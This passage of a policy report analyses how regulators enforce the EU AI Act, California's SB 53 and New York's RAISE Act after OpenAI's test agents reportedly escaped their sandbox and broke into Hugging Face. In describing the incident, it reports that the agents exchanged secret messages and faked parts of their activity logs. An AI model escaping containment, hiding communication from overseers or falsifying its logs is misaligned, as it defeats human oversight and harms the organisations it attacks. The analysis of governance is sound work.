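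In its October requests, the AI Office also asked whether the agents had broken into any organisation based in the EU. The answer could affect the case because Hugging Face is American, and Article 93 allows safety measures against a systemic risk "at Union level". A developer might argue that a break-in abroad does not prove such a risk. The Commission could reply that the next agent to escape could just as easily break into a European hospital's network.

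On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January 2027. Two days later, the Commission still said publicly that it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). California has meanwhile sued OpenAI over the same incident.

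So far the Office has followed responsive regulation closely, moving from voluntary documents to formal requests when the documents fell short. If proceedings open in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. That is slow compared with the ten days Italy's regulator took to restrict ChatGPT after a data leak, but the Office also had to start using a new law during those months. The companies would also find it hard to defy a safety regulator in public, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower AI development so that safety research can catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea.

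### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers have argued since October that this puts both incidents outside the Office's powers, because they happened during tests. The wording gives them a good case. The Act's preamble also extends the exemption to research aimed at a product, so a company that plans to sell the model still qualifies.

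People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's notification duty supports this view. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is *developing* one of the most advanced models, and this duty would make little sense if the Act applied only to released models. The companies could answer that a specific duty to notify does not bring the rest of the development process under the Act.

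Whether the exemption applies depends partly on which models the companies were testing. It covers only the period before a model reaches the market, so it should not protect tests of a model that customers already use. A model that the developer uses only internally is a harder case. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exemption as covering training and experiments before any deployment, whether internal or external. On that reading, a developer whose engineers already use a model for their daily work may have lost the exemption. It adds that the position of general-purpose models used internally remains uncertain. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because they keep it in-house.

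The exemption also does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned, temporary trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. The Commission might still argue that it applies when an agent breaks into a real company, because the agent is then clearly operating outside the laboratory.

OpenAI could also object that a fine for the break-in would be retroactive. The duties already applied when its agent broke into Hugging Face, but this was before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after that date, such as inadequate containment of later tests.

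The Commission's safest approach may be to examine the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell, rather than the tests. It could ask whether the companies updated their risk assessments for those models after the break-ins. Article 55 clearly covers those models, so the exemption would not matter much. But this approach would do less to make developers contain their most capable models before release, when outsiders know least about them.

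Under the current text, the companies probably have the better argument when only researchers have tested a model, and the Commission probably does once the model is on sale. Everyday internal use is less clear, and the EU courts could take years to settle the question. Until then, a developer's lawyers can reasonably advise that the Commission is unlikely to fine the company over a test of an unreleased model. Legislators could narrow the exemption, but they have only just finished amending the Act.

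## California's frontier AI law and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents, while the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers about the same incident. The state sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older areas of law than AI regulation. California's law for frontier developers, SB 53, took effect eleven months ago, but the state has not announced any penalties under it.

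### What SB 53 can punish

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write their own safety rules and follow them. These are developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

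Under the law's penalty clause (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reproduced by Public.Law), a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for them.

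For the smallest company the clause covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. A developer with revenue of $30 billion would take in that much in under 20 minutes. The hypothetical developer from the start of this report is about that size and faces a maximum fine of €900 million under the EU AI Act. California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to threaten it with a similar sum.

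Legislators originally planned a maximum penalty of $10 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the final vote, lists the changes they made to win over opponents. Besides lowering the penalty, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Losing the audits probably did more harm than lowering the penalty, because an auditor could have found breaches that the state has no other way of detecting, while even $10 million would do little to deter a company with revenue in the billions.

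*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy, so the law's defenders can argue that it was not designed mainly to punish. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose what they know, and public bodies check their claims. But a company that does not expect the state to check its claims has less reason to disclose anything unwelcome.

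### Allegations about OpenAI's model releases

The first public allegation came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

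OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

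In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, including with the release of GPT-6 Astra. To comply with the law, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the four dangers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

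OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the new document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the older policy has no category for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July.

The September allegation looks stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a report contains a risk tier, whereas the February dispute depended on how to read an unclear sentence. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of such assessments with each new model. A court could still accept that the older assessments were close enough. The state has not announced any action over either allegation.

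The dispute also points to a weakness in the design of SB 53, which is that strict enforcement might lead developers to write vaguer frameworks unless the state also sets a minimum for what they must contain. OpenAI exposed itself to the September complaint by making a specific promise. If it had written only that it would "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had little to check. Developers can revise their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a cautious lawyer would advise them to promise less.

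### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. During drafting, legislators limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out.

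At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as reasons that nobody was hurt and that the agents were taking part in a safety evaluation.

The Attorney General could challenge the second reason. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure how well its models could hack, and some of the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. He could argue that the test was not designed to bring out the secret messages or faked logs, so the exclusion does not apply. But he would also have to prove the higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's lawyers could quote the state's own emergency office against him.

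Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of reported incidents. If it has received few or no reports, outsiders will not be able to tell whether this is because developers had few incidents, because the definition of an incident is narrow, or because developers did not report them.

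OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It proposed making developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stricter security requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the head of an AI software company who thinks such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that they may also be necessary. Supporting the rules costs OpenAI little, because it says it has already paid for much of this work and the maximum penalty would still be $1 million.

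### From investigation to lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company less than seven weeks later, and less than four months after it disclosed the incident.

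The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. The state alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. The complaint says that in the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

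The deception claim rests on OpenAI's public statements that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state argues that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI also broke its own internal policies.

The complaint's title page lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets a prosecutor use a breach of another law as evidence of unfair competition. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. That allegation closely resembles a breach of SB 53, but the state uses it to argue that the company's public assurances were false.

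Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

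OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General and would keep sharing information. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published.

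The independent report is useful evidence of what the agents did but contains little about what OpenAI knew and when, which the state needs to prove. Mission Local reports that the two research groups behind it, METR and Redwood Research, agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. They could study only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

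This may be one reason Bonta sued so quickly. Once a lawsuit is under way, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. Suing is a risky way to investigate, because the state has to commit to a version of events before it has seen most of the evidence.

### What the state could win

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

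| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | A missing or false document, an unreported incident or a broken framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Interference with rights that many people share |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation and defendant | None |
| Other remedies | None in the penalty clause | Court orders, return of money | Order to remove the danger |

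The size of the civil penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation per defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single SB 53 violation. If the judge counted each of a million misled customers as a violation and set the penalty at only $100 each, the total would be $100 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under this law and a similar one on false advertising. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation.

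Such penalties can also take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, six years before the appeals court ruled. On the same timetable, OpenAI would pay in 2032 or later. The state sued OpenAI quickly, but a lawsuit is only an accusation, closer to the European Commission's preliminary findings than to a fine.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the penalty. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI has said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A judge could require such safeguards and punish breaches as contempt of court. As with Italy's order against ChatGPT, the threat to the company's business would matter more than the penalty.

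The nuisance claim seems weaker than the deception claim. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. OpenAI can argue that each attack harmed a particular organisation and not the public as a whole. The state answers that any computer connected to the internet could be next. To accept this, the court would have to treat a risk to everyone as an interference with public rights. The deception claim is more conventional, because the state can compare what OpenAI said about its oversight with what it did. But OpenAI may reply that general assurances about safety did not mislead any particular customer.

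### Why use an old law for a new problem?

Bonta had good reasons to sue under the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53. The state had already said that SB 53 did not require a report of the break-in, and the law's penalty clause provides no way to order safer testing. Courts have interpreted the Unfair Competition Law for decades, while SB 53 is untested, so the state probably has a better chance of surviving an appeal under the older law. A developer also can't weaken its obligations under the older law by rewriting its own framework.

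Other states have made the same choice. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The suit alleges deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, among other claims, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, 15 Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have broken consumer law and told it to preserve its records. A developer that satisfies one state may therefore still face a case in another, which raises the chance of some sanction. The pressure also comes from both parties, so a company cannot expect a change of party to end it.

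Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that develop AI. They ask for court orders rather than money. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which could stop the case early. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI will find it harder to say that it has been singled out.

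Under general law, developers have little advance notice of what is required. The terms "unfair" and "nuisance" don't specify how secure a test environment has to be. Even a careful developer could therefore lose such a case after bad luck with an agent, which weakens deterrence in the same way as the wrongful convictions Polinsky and Shavell describe. SB 53 at least names the documents a company must produce. The state could reduce the problem by publishing the testing standards it would accept, or by writing them into a public settlement.

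The lawsuit makes it more credible that California will pursue a developer after a public disaster, but it adds much less to the credibility of SB 53. The developers' lawyers have seen a watchdog allege specific breaches of SB 53 twice in a year without any public response, and have seen the state use another law when it wanted to act. They could reasonably conclude that a missing risk assessment will go unpunished as long as nothing goes visibly wrong. The same Attorney General enforces both laws, so a win against OpenAI might still improve other developers' compliance with SB 53, just as fines on individual paper mills improved compliance at neighbouring mills. But even a small penalty under SB 53 would show more directly that the state is willing to enforce it.

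California could also enforce a binding agreement with OpenAI if the company broke it. Bonta required the agreement in 2025 before he allowed OpenAI to restructure. It contains security commitments that the company negotiated, including a committee that reviews the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. No other frontier developer is known to have made such commitments to California, so the agreement adds little pressure on the rest of the industry. Bonta said in September that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*.

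### New York's RAISE Act

New York will start enforcing its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

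New York's higher maximum for repeat violations fits the enforcement pyramid, but $3 million is still too little to deter a large developer. The supervising office may matter more. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General brings the cases, but supervising AI companies is not the main job of either. A dedicated office can learn what a good risk assessment looks like and notice when one is missing. Its value will depend on whether it can hire people with the right skills, which the EU's AI Office has found difficult. New York also amended its law to bring it closer to California's, so it may now have the same narrow definition of an incident.

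Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Three large states have similar rules, so a developer would gain little by avoiding any one of them.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could end all three laws at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. The Senate draft reported in September 2026 would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. According to Mission Local, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law that month.

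Even an unsuccessful attempt to override SB 53 can weaken enforcement, because companies give less weight to a penalty they may never have to pay. With the odds and delay used earlier in this report, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of about $119,000. If there were also a 15 percent chance in each of the six years that Congress would override SB 53, and an override ended pending cases, the expected cost would fall to about $45,000.

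If Congress overrode the state AI laws, the effect on safety would depend on what replaced them. A federal authority that could block a dangerous model would threaten developers far more than any penalty in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Congress replaced the laws with nothing, only voluntary commitments and general law would remain. Congress would find it harder to override the laws in Bonta's case because they apply to every kind of business. That gives state prosecutors another reason to rely on them, and developers another reason to take them more seriously than the laws written for AI.

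## Whether slow enforcement leads frontier AI developers to break the rules on purpose

By early December 2026, sixteen months after the first EU duties began to apply, no authority had fined a frontier developer under an AI safety law. Some developers may break these laws on purpose, because weak early enforcement lowers the penalty they expect and cutting safety work helps them in a race with competitors. AI is also improving so quickly that the most dangerous capabilities may emerge before authorities impose any sanction.

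The worry about slow enforcement is well founded, but the evidence that developers break the rules on purpose is much weaker. Nobody seems to have documented a frontier developer breaking an AI safety law because it judged the penalty too small. Developers have read their duties narrowly and weakened their own promises, and slow enforcement probably encourages both.

### What companies learn from a quiet regulator

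Companies do not know how strict a new authority will be, so they learn from how often it acts on breaches. Suppose a developer's lawyers think the authority is equally likely to be strict, acting on 60 percent of breaches within a year, or lenient, acting on 10 percent. They would initially put the yearly chance of action at 35 percent. If the authority does nothing for a year about a breach that everyone can see, their estimate falls to about 25 percent under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence). After a second year without action, it falls to about 18 percent.

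If the authority had acted in the first year, the estimate would have risen to 53 percent. A first sanction after two years without enforcement brings the estimate back only to 37 percent, roughly where it started, so an authority that waits uses its first sanction to regain the credibility it lost.

Real companies may learn less from a lack of enforcement than this suggests. When outsiders can't see a breach, lawyers can't tell whether the authority tolerated it or never noticed it. The website rebound of 2018 began too early to be just a response to the absence of fines. The firms in Harrington's puzzle also often complied despite weak enforcement.

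California comes closest to the example, because it has not publicly responded to either of the Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI. The European Commission has been quicker to use its new powers, so developers in the EU have seen little inaction to learn from yet.

### What a race adds

A developer in a race gains more from skipping safety work than it saves on the work itself. Suppose two equally good developers compete for a market worth €1 billion to the winner. If both run a full safety evaluation, or both skip it, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips it, that developer launches earlier and wins 70 percent of the time. Skipping therefore adds €200 million to a developer's expected earnings whatever its rival does.

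Each skipped evaluation also adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost each developer €5 billion in lost business and the public €100 billion. A developer that skips an evaluation will count its own expected loss of €50 million, but not its rival's €50 million or the public's €1 billion. After subtracting its own expected loss, it still gains €150 million, which is more than the expected penalty of €107 million from the example at the start of this report.

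Both developers therefore skip the evaluation, and neither gains an advantage. Each can expect €293 million after accounting for the expected penalty and the doubled accident risk, compared with €500 million if both had complied. Doubling the chance of a sanction would raise the expected penalty to €213 million and make both comply. Developers in this position would benefit from strict enforcement against everyone, including themselves.

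*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models such a race, separates the pressure to go fast into impatience, the harm that a developer ignores because others bear it, and the contest for the prize. It also summarises earlier models, including one from 2016 by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety, and one from 2026 by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In the second model, the firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities.

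This last result suggests that disclosure rules could ease a race even without fines, if rivals can see what each developer discloses. But much of what developers disclose is confidential. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of internally used models, and the state's emergency office now receives confidential summaries.

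A weak rule can also do harm if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer, a specialist that adapts its model, and a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for one or both. A weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no rule at all. The developer may do less safety work when it knows the specialist must do some. Because the paper assumes strict penalties, this result is little evidence about the effects of weak enforcement. It still supports concentrating on the companies that train general-purpose models.

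The models fit how developers have treated their voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if an AI model approaches a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on their competitors. In 2026, the heads of the leading companies endorsed slowing down on condition that rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

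Breaking a voluntary pledge is legal, and a company that drops a pledge its rivals never made might still obey a law that binds them all. But the retreat shows how developers treat a burdensome safety commitment that nobody can enforce. If they come to see the AI Act as burdensome and unenforceable too, they will probably treat it similarly.

### How far capabilities grow before a sanction

If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during an enforcement lag of *L* months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. It estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert.

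*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the newest doubling time at about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) estimated 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 196 days (about 6.5 months) for the whole period since 2019. The table applies all three doubling times to lags from earlier cases.

| Enforcement lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
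|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (French cookie fine on Google) | 5.7 times | 4.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 months (EU duties without sanctions) | 10 times | 6.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 24 months (average fine under the Digital Services Act) | 102 times | 48 times | 13 times |
| 43 months (Irish fine on TikTok) | about 3,900 times | about 1,000 times | 98 times |

An authority would have about 12 months to act before task length grew tenfold at the fastest of these rates, and 21 or 22 months at the slowest. The French regulator's Google case would have met both limits, but the Commission's average time under the Digital Services Act is too long for either. Growth by a factor of thousands mainly suggests that nobody can predict what models will do after such a lag.

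Task length is a rough guide to what models can do. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, like a freelancer in the first week of a project, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do an experienced employee's daily work. METR also warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set of tasks, which is one reason it has since added longer ones.

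Outside that setting, progress looks slower. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that the gap is growing, which suggests that the doubling time for real work is longer too.

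There are also statistical problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent, while the task lengths could be off by a factor of more than two.

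A model's danger depends on whether it crosses particular thresholds, such as being able to break into a well-defended network, and does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. Models may already have crossed at least one such threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser in the first half of 2026, and wrote working exploits for them, sometimes for under $50 a run. At that time, the Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act.

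Governments can nevertheless intervene much sooner than they can impose a fine. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended, citing national security under export control rules. The table's enforcement lag measures the wait for a penalty, so it overstates how long a dangerous model would stay on sale if a government saw the danger and had the power to stop it. The danger is harder to see, however, when the developer has skipped an evaluation.

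Assuming a fixed doubling time could also overestimate the time left. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers outside the company cannot check the estimate properly.

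### Forms of noncompliance, and the question of intent

The table lists ways in which a developer could avoid its duties, with the nearest documented case for each. Several of them are legal.

| Form | Nearest documented case | Evidence of a deliberate breach |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing documents | Many AI companies published little or nothing about their training data by August 2026 | Some: the duty is clear, and silence may help in copyright suits |
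| Thin or incomplete reports | X left Grok out of three yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act | Unclear: X may dispute that the duty covers Grok |
| Narrow readings of scope | OpenAI held that its framework did not require extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Unclear: OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous |
| Keeping a model internal to avoid a law | None known | None |
| Staying out of a code | Meta has not signed the EU Code of Practice | None: signing is voluntary |
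| Leaving a market | None known over an AI safety law; DeepSeek stayed out of Italy after a data protection order | None: a company may withdraw |
| Long litigation | None yet over a fine under an AI safety law; OpenAI won its Italian data protection appeal | None: a company may appeal |

A company may miss a legal duty for at least three reasons. It may have weighed the penalty and decided to break the rule, it may honestly believe that the rule does not apply, or it may lack the people or methods to comply. Higher fines deter the first kind of company, while the second needs a clear ruling and the third needs guidance and time.

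Companies rarely write down that they chose to break a law, so an authority usually has to infer intent from conduct. The strongest sign would be an internal document that compares the expected penalty with the cost of delay. Continuing a practice after a clear warning, or complying only where someone checks, would also be suspicious. A company that fixes a fault within days of an inspection was evidently able to comply earlier, but it may not have known about the fault.

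By these standards, the missing training data summaries are the most likely to be a deliberate breach. Companies know at least roughly what data they used, and the Commission had told them what to publish. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex looks more like legal doubt, though OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and so had some control over how clear it was. Lawyers' use of the AI Act's research exemption also reflects legal doubt, since the wording gives them a reasonable case.

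The Commission can fine a developer for negligence under the AI Act, so it does not always need to prove intent. SB 53 is more lenient in one respect. According to the California Assembly, legislators added an exemption for false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that asks for a legal opinion before publishing an optimistic statement would find it easier to claim this exemption.

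Campaigners sometimes accuse a company of evasion when it has met the letter of a commitment. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, graded OpenAI on its 2025 agreement with California and concluded that it had met the minimum for non-profit control "but not the intent". The agreement gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, which gave it two such directors out of eleven. OpenAI did what it had agreed to do, and California should have asked for more than one director if it wanted a more independent board.

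Models kept internal deserve particular attention because outsiders would be unlikely to notice a skipped evaluation. A developer can use its best model to speed up its own research without any customer seeing it, so an authority would have to ask for the records or hear from an employee. Nobody has shown that a developer kept a model internal to avoid a law.

### How developers score in compliance studies

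Several studies have graded developers, mostly against voluntary promises or good practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The institute averaged the experts' grades on the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and an A+ is 4.3.

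The table also shows which companies signed the EU Code of Practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists Meta and the Chinese companies among those that had not signed by January. Signing the Code counts toward a company's overall score on the index, as an indicator under information sharing, so the safety framework grade is a fairer way to compare signatories with non-signatories.

| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Code of Practice |
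|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Not signed |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Not signed |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Signed |

Signing the Code is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes safety. Mistral signed but ranked last, and it had published neither a full safety framework nor a governance structure. xAI signed the chapter on safety, but reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta refused to sign but rose from sixth to fourth. If the AI Office checks signatories less closely than other companies, it may therefore focus on the wrong companies.

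The grades do not show that anyone broke the law. Reviewers also judged companies on matters such as military contracts, which the safety laws do not cover, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute had to assume that official company reports were true, so a developer that lied convincingly would have received a good grade. A company that disclosed little would have scored badly even if its internal practices were sound.

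In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low and, more importantly for enforcement, many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A typical framework consists of what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which a model that reaches a set capability triggers a set response. These are hard to enforce unless the framework clearly defines both the capability and the response.

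*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies that made safety promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, consistently scored higher than the others. The first companies to sign also scored higher than those that signed two months later. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the first signers did better because the commitments already suited their business. Forum members may also be more able to comply, because the Forum publishes guidance on putting such commitments into practice.

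The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code's safety chapter with documents from more than a dozen companies. It found published precedents for the measures but explicitly did not judge whether any company complied. No study seems to have scored the whole industry against SB 53. The closest equivalent is the Midas Project's allegations against a single company.

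None of these studies can show whether slow enforcement makes compliance worse, because none compares the same companies with and without a credible threat of a fine. The Future of Life Institute's index could soon allow a first comparison. It comes out twice a year and keeps most indicators the same, and its July evidence ended two months before the Commission gained its powers. If framework grades in later editions improve mainly among companies that sell in Europe, enforcement will be a plausible reason.

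### Why developers may comply anyway

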